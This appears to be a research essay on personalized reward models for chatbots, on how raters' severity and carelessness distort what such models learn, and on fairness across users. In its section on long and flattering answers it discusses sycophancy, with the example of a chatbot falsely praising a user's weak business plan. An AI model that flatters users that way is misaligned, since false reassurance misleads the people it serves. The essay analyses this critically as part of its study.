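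Barreto and colleagues argue for personalization using the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users, while one that knows each user's preference can satisfy everyone. But the same split would arise if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose almost at random, in which case knowing the user would not help.

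Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these cases. For a fixed number of choices, however, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the gap between training error and error in the whole population is smallest when every choice comes from a newly sampled rater. Sampling this way may be good for learning about a population, but one choice per person can't reveal a lasting trait.

### A latent variable inferred from past choices

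*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes variational preference learning (VPL) as having two parts. An encoder turns a user's past choices into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarizes them. A decoder then uses this variable to predict the user's rewards for new answers. VPL needs only a few choices from a new user and no retraining.

The latent variable can hold anything that helps predict choices, including how consistent the user is. The choices also don't put different users' rewards on a common scale. For two users with the same tastes, the decoder may produce rewards between −4 and 4 for the consistent one and between −1 and 1 for the careless one. A developer therefore has to rescale rewards before averaging or comparing them across users.

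One way is to replace each reward with the average probability that the user would choose this answer over the alternatives. This puts every user's values between 0 and 1. But the careless user's values would stay close to one half, as if that user had weak preferences.

With very little data, the latent variable may capture neither preferences nor rating habits. Lee and colleagues warn that VPL can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the variable stops carrying information about the user, so everyone gets much the same reward model.

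### Written personas

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with text. Its model reads a user's past choices and any stated wishes, writes a short persona, derives weighted criteria from it, and scores each answer against them. The reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for predicting the user's choice and for covering the user's explicit criteria.

The researchers also group users around 50 prototypes. The model can then write several sets of criteria for one user and combine the resulting scores with scores from similar users' criteria.

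Users can read a written persona and object to it, but it can still present a habit as a preference. If someone picks the longer answer without reading either, the model may write that this person values depth, and training will reward that description as long as it predicts their choices.

When users rate how much they want various qualities in an answer, those ratings also partly reflect their rating habits. In a preliminary test on PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each participant's ratings of how much such qualities mattered, such as 98 for fluency and 20 for diversity. This raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.6%. Participants' written descriptions of the answers they wanted, which don't depend on a rating scale, raised accuracy to 64.2%.

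### Accuracy with simulated and real users

Personalized reward models do much better with simulated users than with real ones. Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PersonalLLM, a dataset whose users are mixtures of existing reward models. In the most diverse version, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. On PRISM, which has real users, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. VPL did worse than the pooled model on both datasets. As Dong and colleagues point out, simulated users are perfectly consistent, so tests on them can't show whether a method treats careless ratings as preferences.

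Zhang and colleagues also found a modest gain on a filtered version of PRISM. P-GenRM scored 65.3%, and 68.1% when it combined many sets of criteria, compared with 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. These gains are larger than the 0.13 percentage points that Chen and colleagues got from personal information. But P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before it scores an answer, which the pooled model does not, so its lead may not come entirely from personalization.

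#### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, avoid ratings when they define the right answer. They use 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that this user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that deliberately avoids them. A reward model is correct if it prefers the first. The table shows some of the results:

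| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

Newer models may score higher. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, had the best results even though it had no information about the users in this test. This suggests that the chosen and rejected answers differ in more than personal fit. Human annotators gave the rejected answers average helpfulness scores of 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones. Ma and colleagues consider the two sets equivalent in general quality, and attribute the above-chance results to what each user wants overlapping with what most people want.

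Adding a user's past questions to the input generally made predictions less accurate. The drop mostly disappeared when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, and accuracy often rose above its level without the questions.

High accuracy on this benchmark would show that a model can recognize what a user needs, but not that it can separate preferences from rating habits, because the benchmark contains no user ratings.

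### PRISM-X

PRISM-X tested personalization on the people whose feedback had trained the model. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM feedback (pooled tuning);
- the same model after P-RLHF, with the participant's own embedding (personal tuning);
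- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt (prompting). The model had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either demographics alone or also the participant's stated preferences and a profile written by GPT-4o.

Each participant held conversations on the original study's three themes and on a new one, their emotional wellbeing. For each theme, they wrote one opening prompt, saw replies from all four models and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

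| Model | Picked first | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, including on emotional wellbeing. Personal tuning had a much smaller advantage over pooled tuning, with a rating gap of 1.46 points (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 2.8). The gap in first choices was borderline significant (p = .054 after correction for multiple tests), and the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation.

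Shenfeld and colleagues report that real users preferred PReF's personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. PRISM-X shows that tuning on other people's feedback can also beat an untuned model, which makes such a comparison hard to interpret.

Rater severity could not have biased the PRISM-X comparison, because each participant rated all four models. Participants differed in their overall rating level, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, eight times the gap between personal and pooled tuning. They had used the same kind of slider in a 2023 study, so a researcher could compare each person's average rating in the two studies. A high correlation would be evidence that rating levels last for years, although lasting tastes could also contribute.

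Participants' stated preferences seemed stable. When the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% since then. The 92% may be somewhat too high because some people tend to agree with any statement. Nearly half of the participants edited their text, but most changes were small.

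A halo effect may also have influenced participants' judgments of personalization. Kirk and colleagues asked which opening reply felt most personalized, and in 79.4% of trials participants named the one they liked best. Participants later rated the pooled model as more personalized than the prompted one, although only the prompted one had any information about them. A reply that fits well may reasonably feel personal, but users' impressions are poor evidence that a system has learned anything about them.

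### Why was the margin so small?

People may want similar things. Training on a diverse population did not make the model worse for individuals, and Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because most users benefit from shared preferences. The pooled model can also adapt to users through their prompts. If people who ask about tax law tend to want exact figures, it can learn to give exact figures in replies about tax law without information about who is asking. Fradkin and colleagues predicted a larger benefit from knowing users' tastes, but only in a simulation.

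Another explanation is that the embeddings missed real differences in taste. Most participants had only six conversations in PRISM, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is too few to learn a person's tastes. Tastes may also have changed over the two years in ways that participants' general statements would not show.

Noise in participants' judgments is a weaker explanation for the personal model's small advantage. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials, even though they rated and ranked the same conversations in one sitting. But random errors in the ratings make the difference between averages less certain without making it smaller. Errors do shrink differences in first choices, but not enough to hide a large advantage. When participants picked one of the two tuned models, they picked the personal one 53% of the time. If 40% of these picks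 had been coin flips, the other 60% would still have favored it only 55% to 45%. Noise in the original 2023 feedback is a bigger concern, because it would have made the embeddings worse.

Even the small margin may not come from personal information. The personal model has an embedding for each user, but it was also trained by a different method from the pooled model. It also scored highest for flattery and specific detail, and might have done so with any user's embedding.

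Kirk and colleagues point out that the personal model still beat the base model after they controlled for length, and suggest that the embeddings capture preferences beyond a taste for longer answers. But the pooled model also kept an advantage over the base model in ratings and rankings, so the comparison between the two tuned models is more relevant. Controlling for length reduced their rating gap from 1.46 to 0.72 points, although length after a full conversation is hard to interpret because people may talk longer with a model they like. In the opening choices, which avoid this problem, the odds of picking the personal model were about 12% higher than for the pooled one both before and after the adjustment. Length therefore doesn't explain the difference in first choices, but that difference was only borderline to begin with.

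### Swapping user vectors

A direct test would show participants replies from the personal model using their own embedding, a stranger's embedding and the generic embedding. If all three did equally well, the embeddings would contain nothing useful about the individual. In PRISM-X, participants saw the personal model only with their own embedding.

To test whether the embeddings hold only preferences, a researcher could swap them between two users whose ratings of the same answers show the same preferences but different severity. If the embeddings hold only preferences, each user should like the replies just as much after the swap. P-RLHF should pass this test because severity cancels in its loss, but a system trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might fail.

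A harder test for P-RLHF would be to swap the embeddings of a careful user and a careless user who have the same preferences. If the careful user's replies became less personalized, the embeddings would be storing how consistently each user rates. The test would also need a swap between users with different preferences. If that made no difference either, the result of the first swap would mean little.

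Finding matched users would be difficult, since a researcher would first have to measure both their preferences and their habits. It is simpler to copy one user's feedback and change only the habit. For example, the researcher could convert a user's ratings to thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, once with a lenient cutoff and once with a strict one, then train an embedding on each version. To imitate carelessness, they could replace a quarter of the user's choices with random ones. The underlying preferences would be the same in every version, so any systematic difference between the embeddings would come from the habit.

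It is unclear whether anyone has tried swapping users who have the same preferences but rate with different severity. One of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons comes close to a swap with strangers. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM was 65.3% when it scored answers using the user's own criteria, but 57.7% when it used only the criteria of eight similar users. The user's own history clearly helped, but it can include earlier turns of the current conversation, so some of the benefit may come from that conversation rather than from lasting tastes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the useful information was about preferences or rating habits.

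### Is a liking for long or flattering answers a bias?

An embedding without severity or carelessness could still hold dispositions that a developer might not want to serve. In PRISM-X, every additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that a participant would pick it by 1.57. The tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. An AI grader also scored the tuned models half a point higher than the base model on a 10-point scale of sycophancy, which covers flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement. Each additional point on that scale was associated with ratings 2.25 points higher, holding length and the other graded traits constant.

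These are averages, but some people may have a stronger liking for long or flattering answers than others do, and it may last for years. A measurement model can estimate how strong and lasting that liking is, but not whether a chatbot should cater to it. Chatbots have no equivalent of an exam board to decide what makes a good answer, and the people rating the answers are also the users the chatbot is meant to serve.

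One position is that these tastes are preferences like any other. Unlike severity, they depend on what an answer contains, and the user is the one who has to read it. A developer who removes them replaces the user's idea of a good answer with their own. Longer answers may also be better. In PRISM-X the difference was only about eight words, in replies that the researchers had asked the models to keep to around 50. The extra words could well have held something useful, since specific detail predicted ratings more strongly than sycophancy did. Some people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings may also have good reasons to want warmth.

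The opposing position is that the ratings may rest on a mistake. Kirk and colleagues note that people often take length as a sign of quality, so they may reward padding that they would not want if they noticed it. Flattery can mislead them more seriously. Suppose Ben asks about a weak business plan, and the chatbot tells him that it is excellent. He rates the reply 95 because he believes it, but he wanted to know whether the plan would work, and the reply failed to tell him. Even if he makes this mistake consistently for years, his high ratings won't show that flattery serves him well. Kirk and colleagues also cite evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the AI.

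The two sides disagree about what it means for a user to want something. One side says it is enough that the user reliably chooses it, while the other asks whether the user would still choose it after learning the relevant facts. Researchers could test some cases by padding an answer without adding information, pointing out the padding, and asking the user to choose again between the two versions. If the user still prefers the longer one, there is little reason to call that a bias. Otherwise, the developer should stop rewarding length for its own sake.

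Flattery is harder to settle because it mixes tone with content. A chatbot can be warm to Ben and still tell him that his plan is weak, so a developer can satisfy a preference for warmth without giving false reassurance. The sycophancy score in PRISM-X doesn't separate warmth from false reassurance, so it can't show which one participants rewarded. Asking users directly would help, and they seem to prefer it. Participants rated the acceptability of personalization based on their own judgments and stated wishes at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer what they want from other data.

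## Does ignoring rater traits give some users worse models?

A personalized model may serve some users worse than others for at least three reasons. A user may want something uncommon, so what the model learned from other people doesn't suit them. A user may leave too little feedback. Or a user may leave plenty of feedback, but rate in a way that misleads the training method or gives it little information. Only the third reason involves rater traits, and collecting more data from similar people would not fix it.

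*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that more active users give lower average ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.37. In CD ratings, the correlation was only −0.07. If lenient film viewers got worse recommendations, it could be because they rate fewer films. Active viewers may not be harsher, since someone who watches many films may run out of good ones.

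Rater traits could still produce unequal models on their own, even if every user left the same number of ratings.

### Information: thumbs from harsh and lenient users reveal less

Suppose short replies suit a user better than long ones, with qualities of +1 and −1, and that the chance of a thumbs-up is σ(quality − severity). A developer wants to measure the gap between the two kinds of reply. The last column shows how many ratings of each kind would give a standard error of 0.5:

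| Severity | Thumbs-up for short replies | Thumbs-up for long replies | Ratings of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 95% | 73% | 109 |
| 0 (average) | 73% | 27% | 41 |
| +2 (severe) | 27% | 5% | 109 |

The developer finds the gap by converting each approval rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and subtracting one from the other, which cancels out severity. The log-odds are 3 and 1 for the lenient user and 1 and −1 for the average user, so the gap is 2 for both.

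The precision of the estimate does depend on severity. With n ratings of each kind, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly

(1/n) × [1 / (p₁ × (1 − p₁)) + 1 / (p₂ × (1 − p₂))]

For the average user, the two terms in the brackets are both 5.1, which add up to 10.2. For the lenient user, they are 22.1 and 5.1, which add up to 27.2. The lenient user therefore needs about 2.7 times as many ratings as the average user. Almost all of the lenient user's ratings of short replies are thumbs-up, so each one provides little information. The severe user needs as many ratings as the lenient user, because their approval rates are mirror images.

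The factor of 2.7 applies when the developer has to estimate both the user's severity and the gap. If the developer knew the user's severity and the average quality of the two kinds of reply, the factor would be about 1.6. For a user with a severity of −4 or +4 that the developer doesn't know, the factor would be 17.

These numbers are illustrative. A user's thumbs are less informative the further their standard lies from the quality of the replies, so the same person's thumbs can be informative for one chatbot but not for another. If a better chatbot's short and long replies had qualities of 3 and 1, the user with a severity of +2 would give the most informative thumbs, and the average user would need 2.7 times as many.

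Shrinkage can turn this lack of information into a worse model. Suppose the true gap varies between users with a variance of 1, and each user has rated 20 short replies and 20 long ones. The weight on a user's own data is then 1 / (1 + 10.2/20) = 0.66 for the average user, but only 1 / (1 + 27.2/20) = 0.42 for the lenient or severe one. If all three have the same unusual taste for long replies, the lenient and severe users will get less personalized models, although they rated just as often. (This is a different problem from the small losses that PEBS caused for users with ordinary rating habits.)

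Direct comparisons avoid the problem. All three users in the table would pick a short reply over a long one 88% of the time, and about 38 comparisons would give the same precision for each.

Villemaud and colleagues identify a related problem in ranking items from a whole population's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the items' scores only run from 0.5 to 1. By their formula, an equally accurate ranking then takes about twice as many users as it would if the scores were also spread from 0 to 1, because the half of users with thresholds below 0.5 approve of everything and their ratings don't help rank the items.

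A finer scale helps only if people use it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers scored single answers from 1 to 5. A model using text features and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The paper suggests that workers differed in their bias toward high or low scores, and notes that they rarely changed their score within a session. The researchers then added a comparison between each answer and the previous one, which forced workers to express a preference. However, 70% of these judgments favored the current answer, which suggests another rating habit.

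### Weight: some users count for more in pooled data

Suppose Ana and Carla each rate answer A 55 and answer B 45, while Grace, who uses the whole scale, rates A 5 and B 100. The averages are 38 for A and 63 for B. A reward model trained to predict raw scores will favor B, although two of the three users prefer A. Grace's extra weight could be fair if she cares more than the others, but she would get the same weight if she simply liked to use the ends of the scale.

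This can also affect personalized models, because they usually have a shared part that learns from everyone, and new users depend on that part the most. But unequal weight matters only where users disagree, so Grace's extra influence would harm nobody if she wanted the same answers as everyone else.

When a developer pools thumbs ratings, a user's severity affects how much their preferences count. Suppose an average user prefers answer A to answer B, and a lenient user prefers B to A just as strongly. At the approval rates in the table, both users approve of A 73% of the time. The average user approves of B 27% of the time and the lenient user 95%, for a mean of 61%. A has the higher pooled approval rate because the average user's approval differs by 46 percentage points between the answers, and the lenient user's by only 22.

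When users choose directly between two options, consistent users have more influence. If one user picks A 88% of the time and a careless user with the opposite taste picks B 62% of the time, the two pick A 63% of the time on average.

Converting each user's ratings to a common scale before pooling them would reduce Grace's influence, but it can fail when users rate different answers. Suppose Ana rated two poor answers and Ben rated two good ones. If each user's lowest rating becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the better of the poor answers gets a 1 and the worse of the good answers gets a 0.

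Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove more generally that when people score different items, reasonable methods that normalize each person's scores separately can fail to recover the true scores, even if everyone agrees on them. Their method, Mehestan, uses items that several people have scored to find a common scale, and limits how much any one person can change an item's score. Its guarantee of recovering scores everyone agrees on doesn't cover private chats, because it assumes that any two people have scored at least two of the same items and that each of them gave those items different scores.

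*Tensor Completion with Provable Consistency and Fairness Guarantees for Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that centering ratings around zero also gives more weight to people who rate only the films they strongly like or dislike. Chatbot users who rate only very good and very bad replies could gain influence in the same way.

Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows how pooled feedback can change a chatbot for people who never gave any. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of which had received a Love reaction. They labeled the rest as negative examples, including replies that users liked but didn't react to because they never sent Love reactions. The reward model's input was the conversation and the reply, and included nothing about the user's habits.

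Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In the chatbot trained most strongly on the heart reward, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score also fell. Everyone assigned to this version got the new style, whether or not they used hearts. But Han and colleagues broke down the live results by type of conversation, not by users' rating habits, so the results don't show whether people who rarely react were worse off.

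### Filtering: lenient users' mediocre replies become good examples

Some methods train a model to imitate replies that the user liked. Suppose each user in the first table receives 50 short replies and 50 long ones and rates all of them:

| Severity | Replies with a thumbs-up | Share of these that are long |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 84 | 43% |
| 0 (average) | 50 | 27% |
| +2 (severe) | 16 | 15% |

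A model that imitates the lenient user's approved replies will learn to write long replies nearly as often as short ones, although short ones suit this user much better. The severe user's approved replies are better examples, but there are few of them. Filtering therefore affects the two users differently, whereas the loss of information affects both equally.

Conditional fine-tuning, one of the methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues compared with DPO, can have this problem. It labels each training answer as desirable or undesirable, then prompts the trained model for desirable ones. If the labels come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a lenient user's "desirable" answers include many mediocre ones.

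A developer can also put replies the user previously liked in a model's prompt. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) do this with their reward model in *PAFO*. Their examples are the winners of pairwise comparisons, so the user's leniency doesn't affect them, but it would if a developer chose the examples by thumbs-up ratings.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, avoid ratings. They treat a user's own past texts, such as reviews and headlines, as liked examples and other users' texts as disliked ones. A correction keeps the model from unlearning what users have in common. Rating habits can't affect these labels, though they could if the user's history consisted of chatbot replies the user had approved.

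*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) simulates a recommender in which positive feedback moves a user's profile toward an item and negative feedback moves it away by the same amount. With the approval rates above, the average user's profile would move toward short replies and away from long ones. The lenient user's profile would move toward both, and the severe user's would move away from both.

### Which training methods are affected?

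| Training method | Information | Weight | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or DPO on direct choices | Severity has no effect, but inconsistent users reveal less | Consistent users count for more | No |
| Predicting raw ratings by least squares | Users who give nearly everything the same score reveal little | Users who spread their ratings count for more | No |
| KTO or cross-entropy on thumbs | Very lenient and very severe users reveal less | Users with middling approval rates count for more | Partly |
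| Imitating liked replies | The model never sees what the user disliked | Lenient users supply more examples | Yes |

The first row does not cover pairs built from ratings. If a developer drops the ties among these pairs, Carla will supply fewer pairs than Grace, so her feedback will have less influence.

Filtering only partly affects methods that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because they also learn from the replies a user disliked. How well they learn from the difference between liked and disliked replies depends on the reference point for rewards. Ma and colleagues explain that KTO uses the average reward of other answers in the same training batch, while a related method, BCO, uses the midpoint between the average rewards of liked and disliked answers. If a batch mixes users, neither reference point reflects one person's standard. A developer could calculate a separate reference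 point for each user, which would probably correct for some of that user's severity, but it would not supply the information missing from a long run of thumbs-up.

### Evidence on users with uncommon preferences

Most of the direct evidence of unequal results concerns preferences rather than rating habits. Zhao and colleagues tested several reward models on two sets of simulated users. In PersonalLLM, they created 100 users who mostly followed one of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15% of users whose choices the others agreed with least. In DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles of answer. Three of the styles had only 5% of users each and formed the minority, while 60% of users preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. The table shows pair accuracy:

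| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Personalization doesn't reliably help people with uncommon tastes. VPL served the minority slightly worse than the pooled model did. P-RLHF helped a lot but left a gap of 19 percentage points in PersonalLLM.

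PAFO trains a model on all users, then trains a separate copy further on each minority group. It then trains a single model to reproduce the judgments of whichever version suits each user's group, so this final model doesn't need to know a new user's group. On PersonalLLM, PAFO's advantage over giving minority users more weight is uncertain. PAFO scores 75.0% on the minority and reweighting scores 73.3%, but the minority has only 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so the difference is five pairs.

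The gap between minority and majority is much too large to be noise of this kind. Rater traits can't have caused it either, because every user had 20 training pairs and the simulated users chose without error. Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that some users provide fewer or noisier pairs therefore doesn't apply to their own data.

A model trained further on minority data alone reached 86.7% accuracy for the minority in PersonalLLM and 82.7% in DSP, so the minority's preferences were not especially hard to learn either. Its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% and 49.4%, respectively. The main problem seems to be that common preferences dominate the shared training.

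#### A study of preference averaging

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated raters with different preferences. Twenty wanted concise answers, 20 wanted detailed ones and 20 wanted technical ones, and they made 971 comparisons in total. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, ranging from 40.3% to 56.2% across the groups. Clustering raters by the answers they preferred and training a separate model for each cluster raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

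The study is weak evidence that averaging harms minorities. All three groups were the same size, although the paper calls one the majority and the other two minorities. The single model also did worse than a coin toss overall, so it is a poor baseline.

Much of the gap may be noise as well. A quarter of the raters were in the test set, so each group had about 80 comparisons if the groups were equally represented. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of three groups, even if the model served them equally well. The improvement in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, and one would expect it when groups want conflicting things.

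The paper describes its setting as noise-free, but the simulated raters followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time. The technical group was the least consistent, at 80%, so the groups differed slightly in a rating habit. The study can't separate the effect of that small difference from the effect of the much larger differences in what the groups wanted.

#### Normalizing rewards by group

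*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-GRPO, a version of GRPO meant to reduce inequality during reinforcement learning. GRPO standardizes rewards using the average and standard deviation of the rewards for the current prompt. P-GRPO instead uses the average and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for the user's preference group.

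In one test, a language model had to choose which of several films a real MovieLens user watched next. The researchers sorted the users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation. The reward depended on naming the right film in the right format, not on the user's ratings.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
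| GRPO standardized by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

P-GRPO improved accuracy, but most of the gap between groups remained. The paper calls it the most equitable method, although the simpler version in the second row had a slightly smaller gap. VPL's result shows that personalization can raise average accuracy and still widen the gap. Since the groups are demographic and the rewards don't come from ratings, none of these gaps can be attributed to rating habits.

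Wang and colleagues also describe an effect similar to the loss of information in thumbs. When answers either pass or fail, the average size of a standardized reward is 1.0 if a group's pass rate is 50%, but only 0.6 if it is 10% or 90%. With thumbs as the reward, very lenient and very severe users would therefore have less influence on training. Wang and colleagues say that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance, but in their own example, standardizing by each group's average and standard deviation still gives 0.6 and 1.0.

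P-GRPO could bring back the effect of rater severity, which ordinary GRPO removes. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same preference group, whose rewards average 70 with a standard deviation of 20. A reward model that predicts each user's own ratings scores Ana's three drafts 75, 85 and 95, and Ben's three 45, 55 and 65. GRPO standardizes each set separately, so both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. P-GRPO uses the group's mean and standard deviation, so Ana's scores become 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, and Ben's become −1.25, −0.75 and −0.25. Training would then encourage all of Ana's drafts and discourage all of Ben's. To avoid this, a developer could treat each user as a separate group or correct the ratings for severity first.

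### Has anyone tested rater traits directly?

No study seems to give users the same preferences, vary only their rating habits, and measure how good a model each user gets. Villemaud and colleagues come close, with simulated users who agree on the order of the items and differ only in their thresholds, but the study measures the accuracy of one ranking for everyone, not of a model for each user. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* has an adjustable leniency setting that could be used for such a test, though the paper is about echo chambers and the loss of variety in recommendations.

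*The Relationship between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and Rombouts, 2019) provides the closest evidence from real users. In a film dataset, groups of users with more inconsistent ratings received recommendations that matched their tastes across film categories less well. Inconsistent ratings may have misled the recommender. But people with unusual or varied tastes may also look inconsistent and be harder to serve, and the researchers did not hold preferences fixed.

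The case that rater traits lead to worse models therefore rests mainly on calculations like those above. The direction of the effects is fairly certain if users' ratings roughly follow the measurement models, but their size is unknown. The effects could be small compared with those of having uncommon preferences or leaving very few ratings.

Zhao and colleagues' simulated users would be a good starting point for testing this because their true preferences are known. A researcher could make three copies of each user with different severities, collect the same number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from each copy, and train a model on each copy's ratings. The researcher would then use the user's true preferences to score the replies each model chooses. Repeating this with common and uncommon preferences, and with few and many ratings, would show how much each cause contributes.

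The researcher should set a simulated user's severity with a formula instead of asking a language model to play a harsh user. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* found that making simulated users more active also made them easier to please. In one simulator, their satisfaction with films rose from 3.18 to 7.44. An instruction to be harsh might similarly change what a simulated user wants. A test with real users would have a different problem, because their satisfaction ratings would reflect the same habits the researcher is trying to study.

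## How can service to users who rate differently be compared?

The operator of a real chatbot doesn't know its users' true preferences, so it has to judge its service partly by their ratings. Suppose users who write in Portuguese rate their replies 62 out of 100 on average, and users who write in English rate theirs 70. If the operator reports the whole 8-point gap as unequal service, it counts any difference in rating habits as harm. If it first corrects for how harshly users rate, it may also remove signs of real dissatisfaction from the ratings.

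### How a correction can hide bad service

The simplest correction is centering, which subtracts each user's average from all of that user's ratings. The table shows two users from each group:

| User | Average quality of replies | User offset | Average rating | Average after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker 1 | 70 | +5 | 75 | 0 |
| English speaker 2 | 70 | −5 | 65 | 0 |
| Portuguese speaker 1 | 65 | +2 | 67 | 0 |
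| Portuguese speaker 2 | 65 | −8 | 57 | 0 |

Of the 8-point gap, 5 points come from the Portuguese speakers getting worse replies and 3 from their harsher rating. Centering sets every user's average to zero, so it removes the whole gap, including the part caused by worse replies, no matter how large that part is.

Centered ratings can still show changes within one user's history. If replies in Portuguese became 10 points worse halfway through the year, each affected user's centered average would fall from +5 to −5. But if the replies had been bad all year, the centered ratings would not show the problem.

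Because of shrinkage, PEBS removes only part of the gap, though it removes more when people have given more ratings. With the weights calculated earlier and the same service in each case, 4 of the 8 points would remain if everyone had given 5 ratings, 1.6 points with 20 ratings, and 0.4 points with 95.

Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, warn that standardizing each person's answers risks overcorrection, which means removing real differences along with rating habits. Where possible, they prefer to measure the habit separately, using statements with opposite meanings. A chatbot could ask users whether they agree that "the reply answered my question" and that "the reply left out something I needed". Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both, while a badly served user will agree only with the second.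 This wouldn't identify harsh users, though, because they may give the same answers as badly served ones.

Bad service can also change how severely users rate. After a year of poor replies, Portuguese speakers might distrust the chatbot and give low ratings even to good answers. Or they might come to expect little and rate poor replies generously, in which case the raw rating gap would understate the difference in service.

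### When severity depends on the topic

Like the essay raters who were harsher on some criteria than on others, chatbot users may be harsher about some topics. The journal editorial *Rater effects* uses the term differential rater functioning for severity that shifts with some feature of the situation, such as the type of task, the criterion or the group an examinee belongs to. An analyst can add an interaction term to the many-facet Rasch model to represent it:

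log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − extra severity for this topic − step threshold

Each rater's extra severities must average zero across topics.

Niu and colleagues describe a common test for such interactions. The analyst fits the model without the interaction term, calculates the total score each rater should give on each criterion if their severity never changed, and compares these totals with the actual ones. A standardized difference of about 2 or more suggests an interaction.

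Suppose Ben rates 10 shared answers about cooking and 10 about law. He rates the cooking answers 5 points lower than other users do and the legal answers 25 points lower. His general severity is 15 points, with 10 points less for cooking and 10 more for law. If each of his ratings scatters with a standard deviation of 20, the 20-point difference between topics has a standard error of about 9, so ten ratings per topic are barely enough to detect it. The documented default minimum for *analyze_dff*, a software function that runs this kind of test, is also 10 observations. Ben would need to rate that many answers in every topic of interest, and other users would have to rate the same answers.

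Even a clear interaction can have several explanations. Ben may apply a stricter standard to legal answers, or he may be a lawyer who notices mistakes that other people miss. In the second case, an operator that subtracted the difference would discard an expert's valid complaints. Rating habits may also be stronger in users' own chats than on test answers. *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (2009) tentatively found stronger response styles on subjects that mattered more to people personally.

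A habit that a whole group shares is harder to detect than one person's. If only Ben rates legal answers in Portuguese harshly, the operator can detect this by comparing his ratings with other Portuguese speakers' ratings of the same answers. If they all rate such answers harshly, their ratings will agree and look like ratings of poor answers. Niu and colleagues point out that raters can be highly consistent with each other while sharing a bias. Recruiting more Portuguese speakers wouldn't help. The operator could ask bilingual people to rate answers in both languages, but they may not rate as other Portuguese speakers do.

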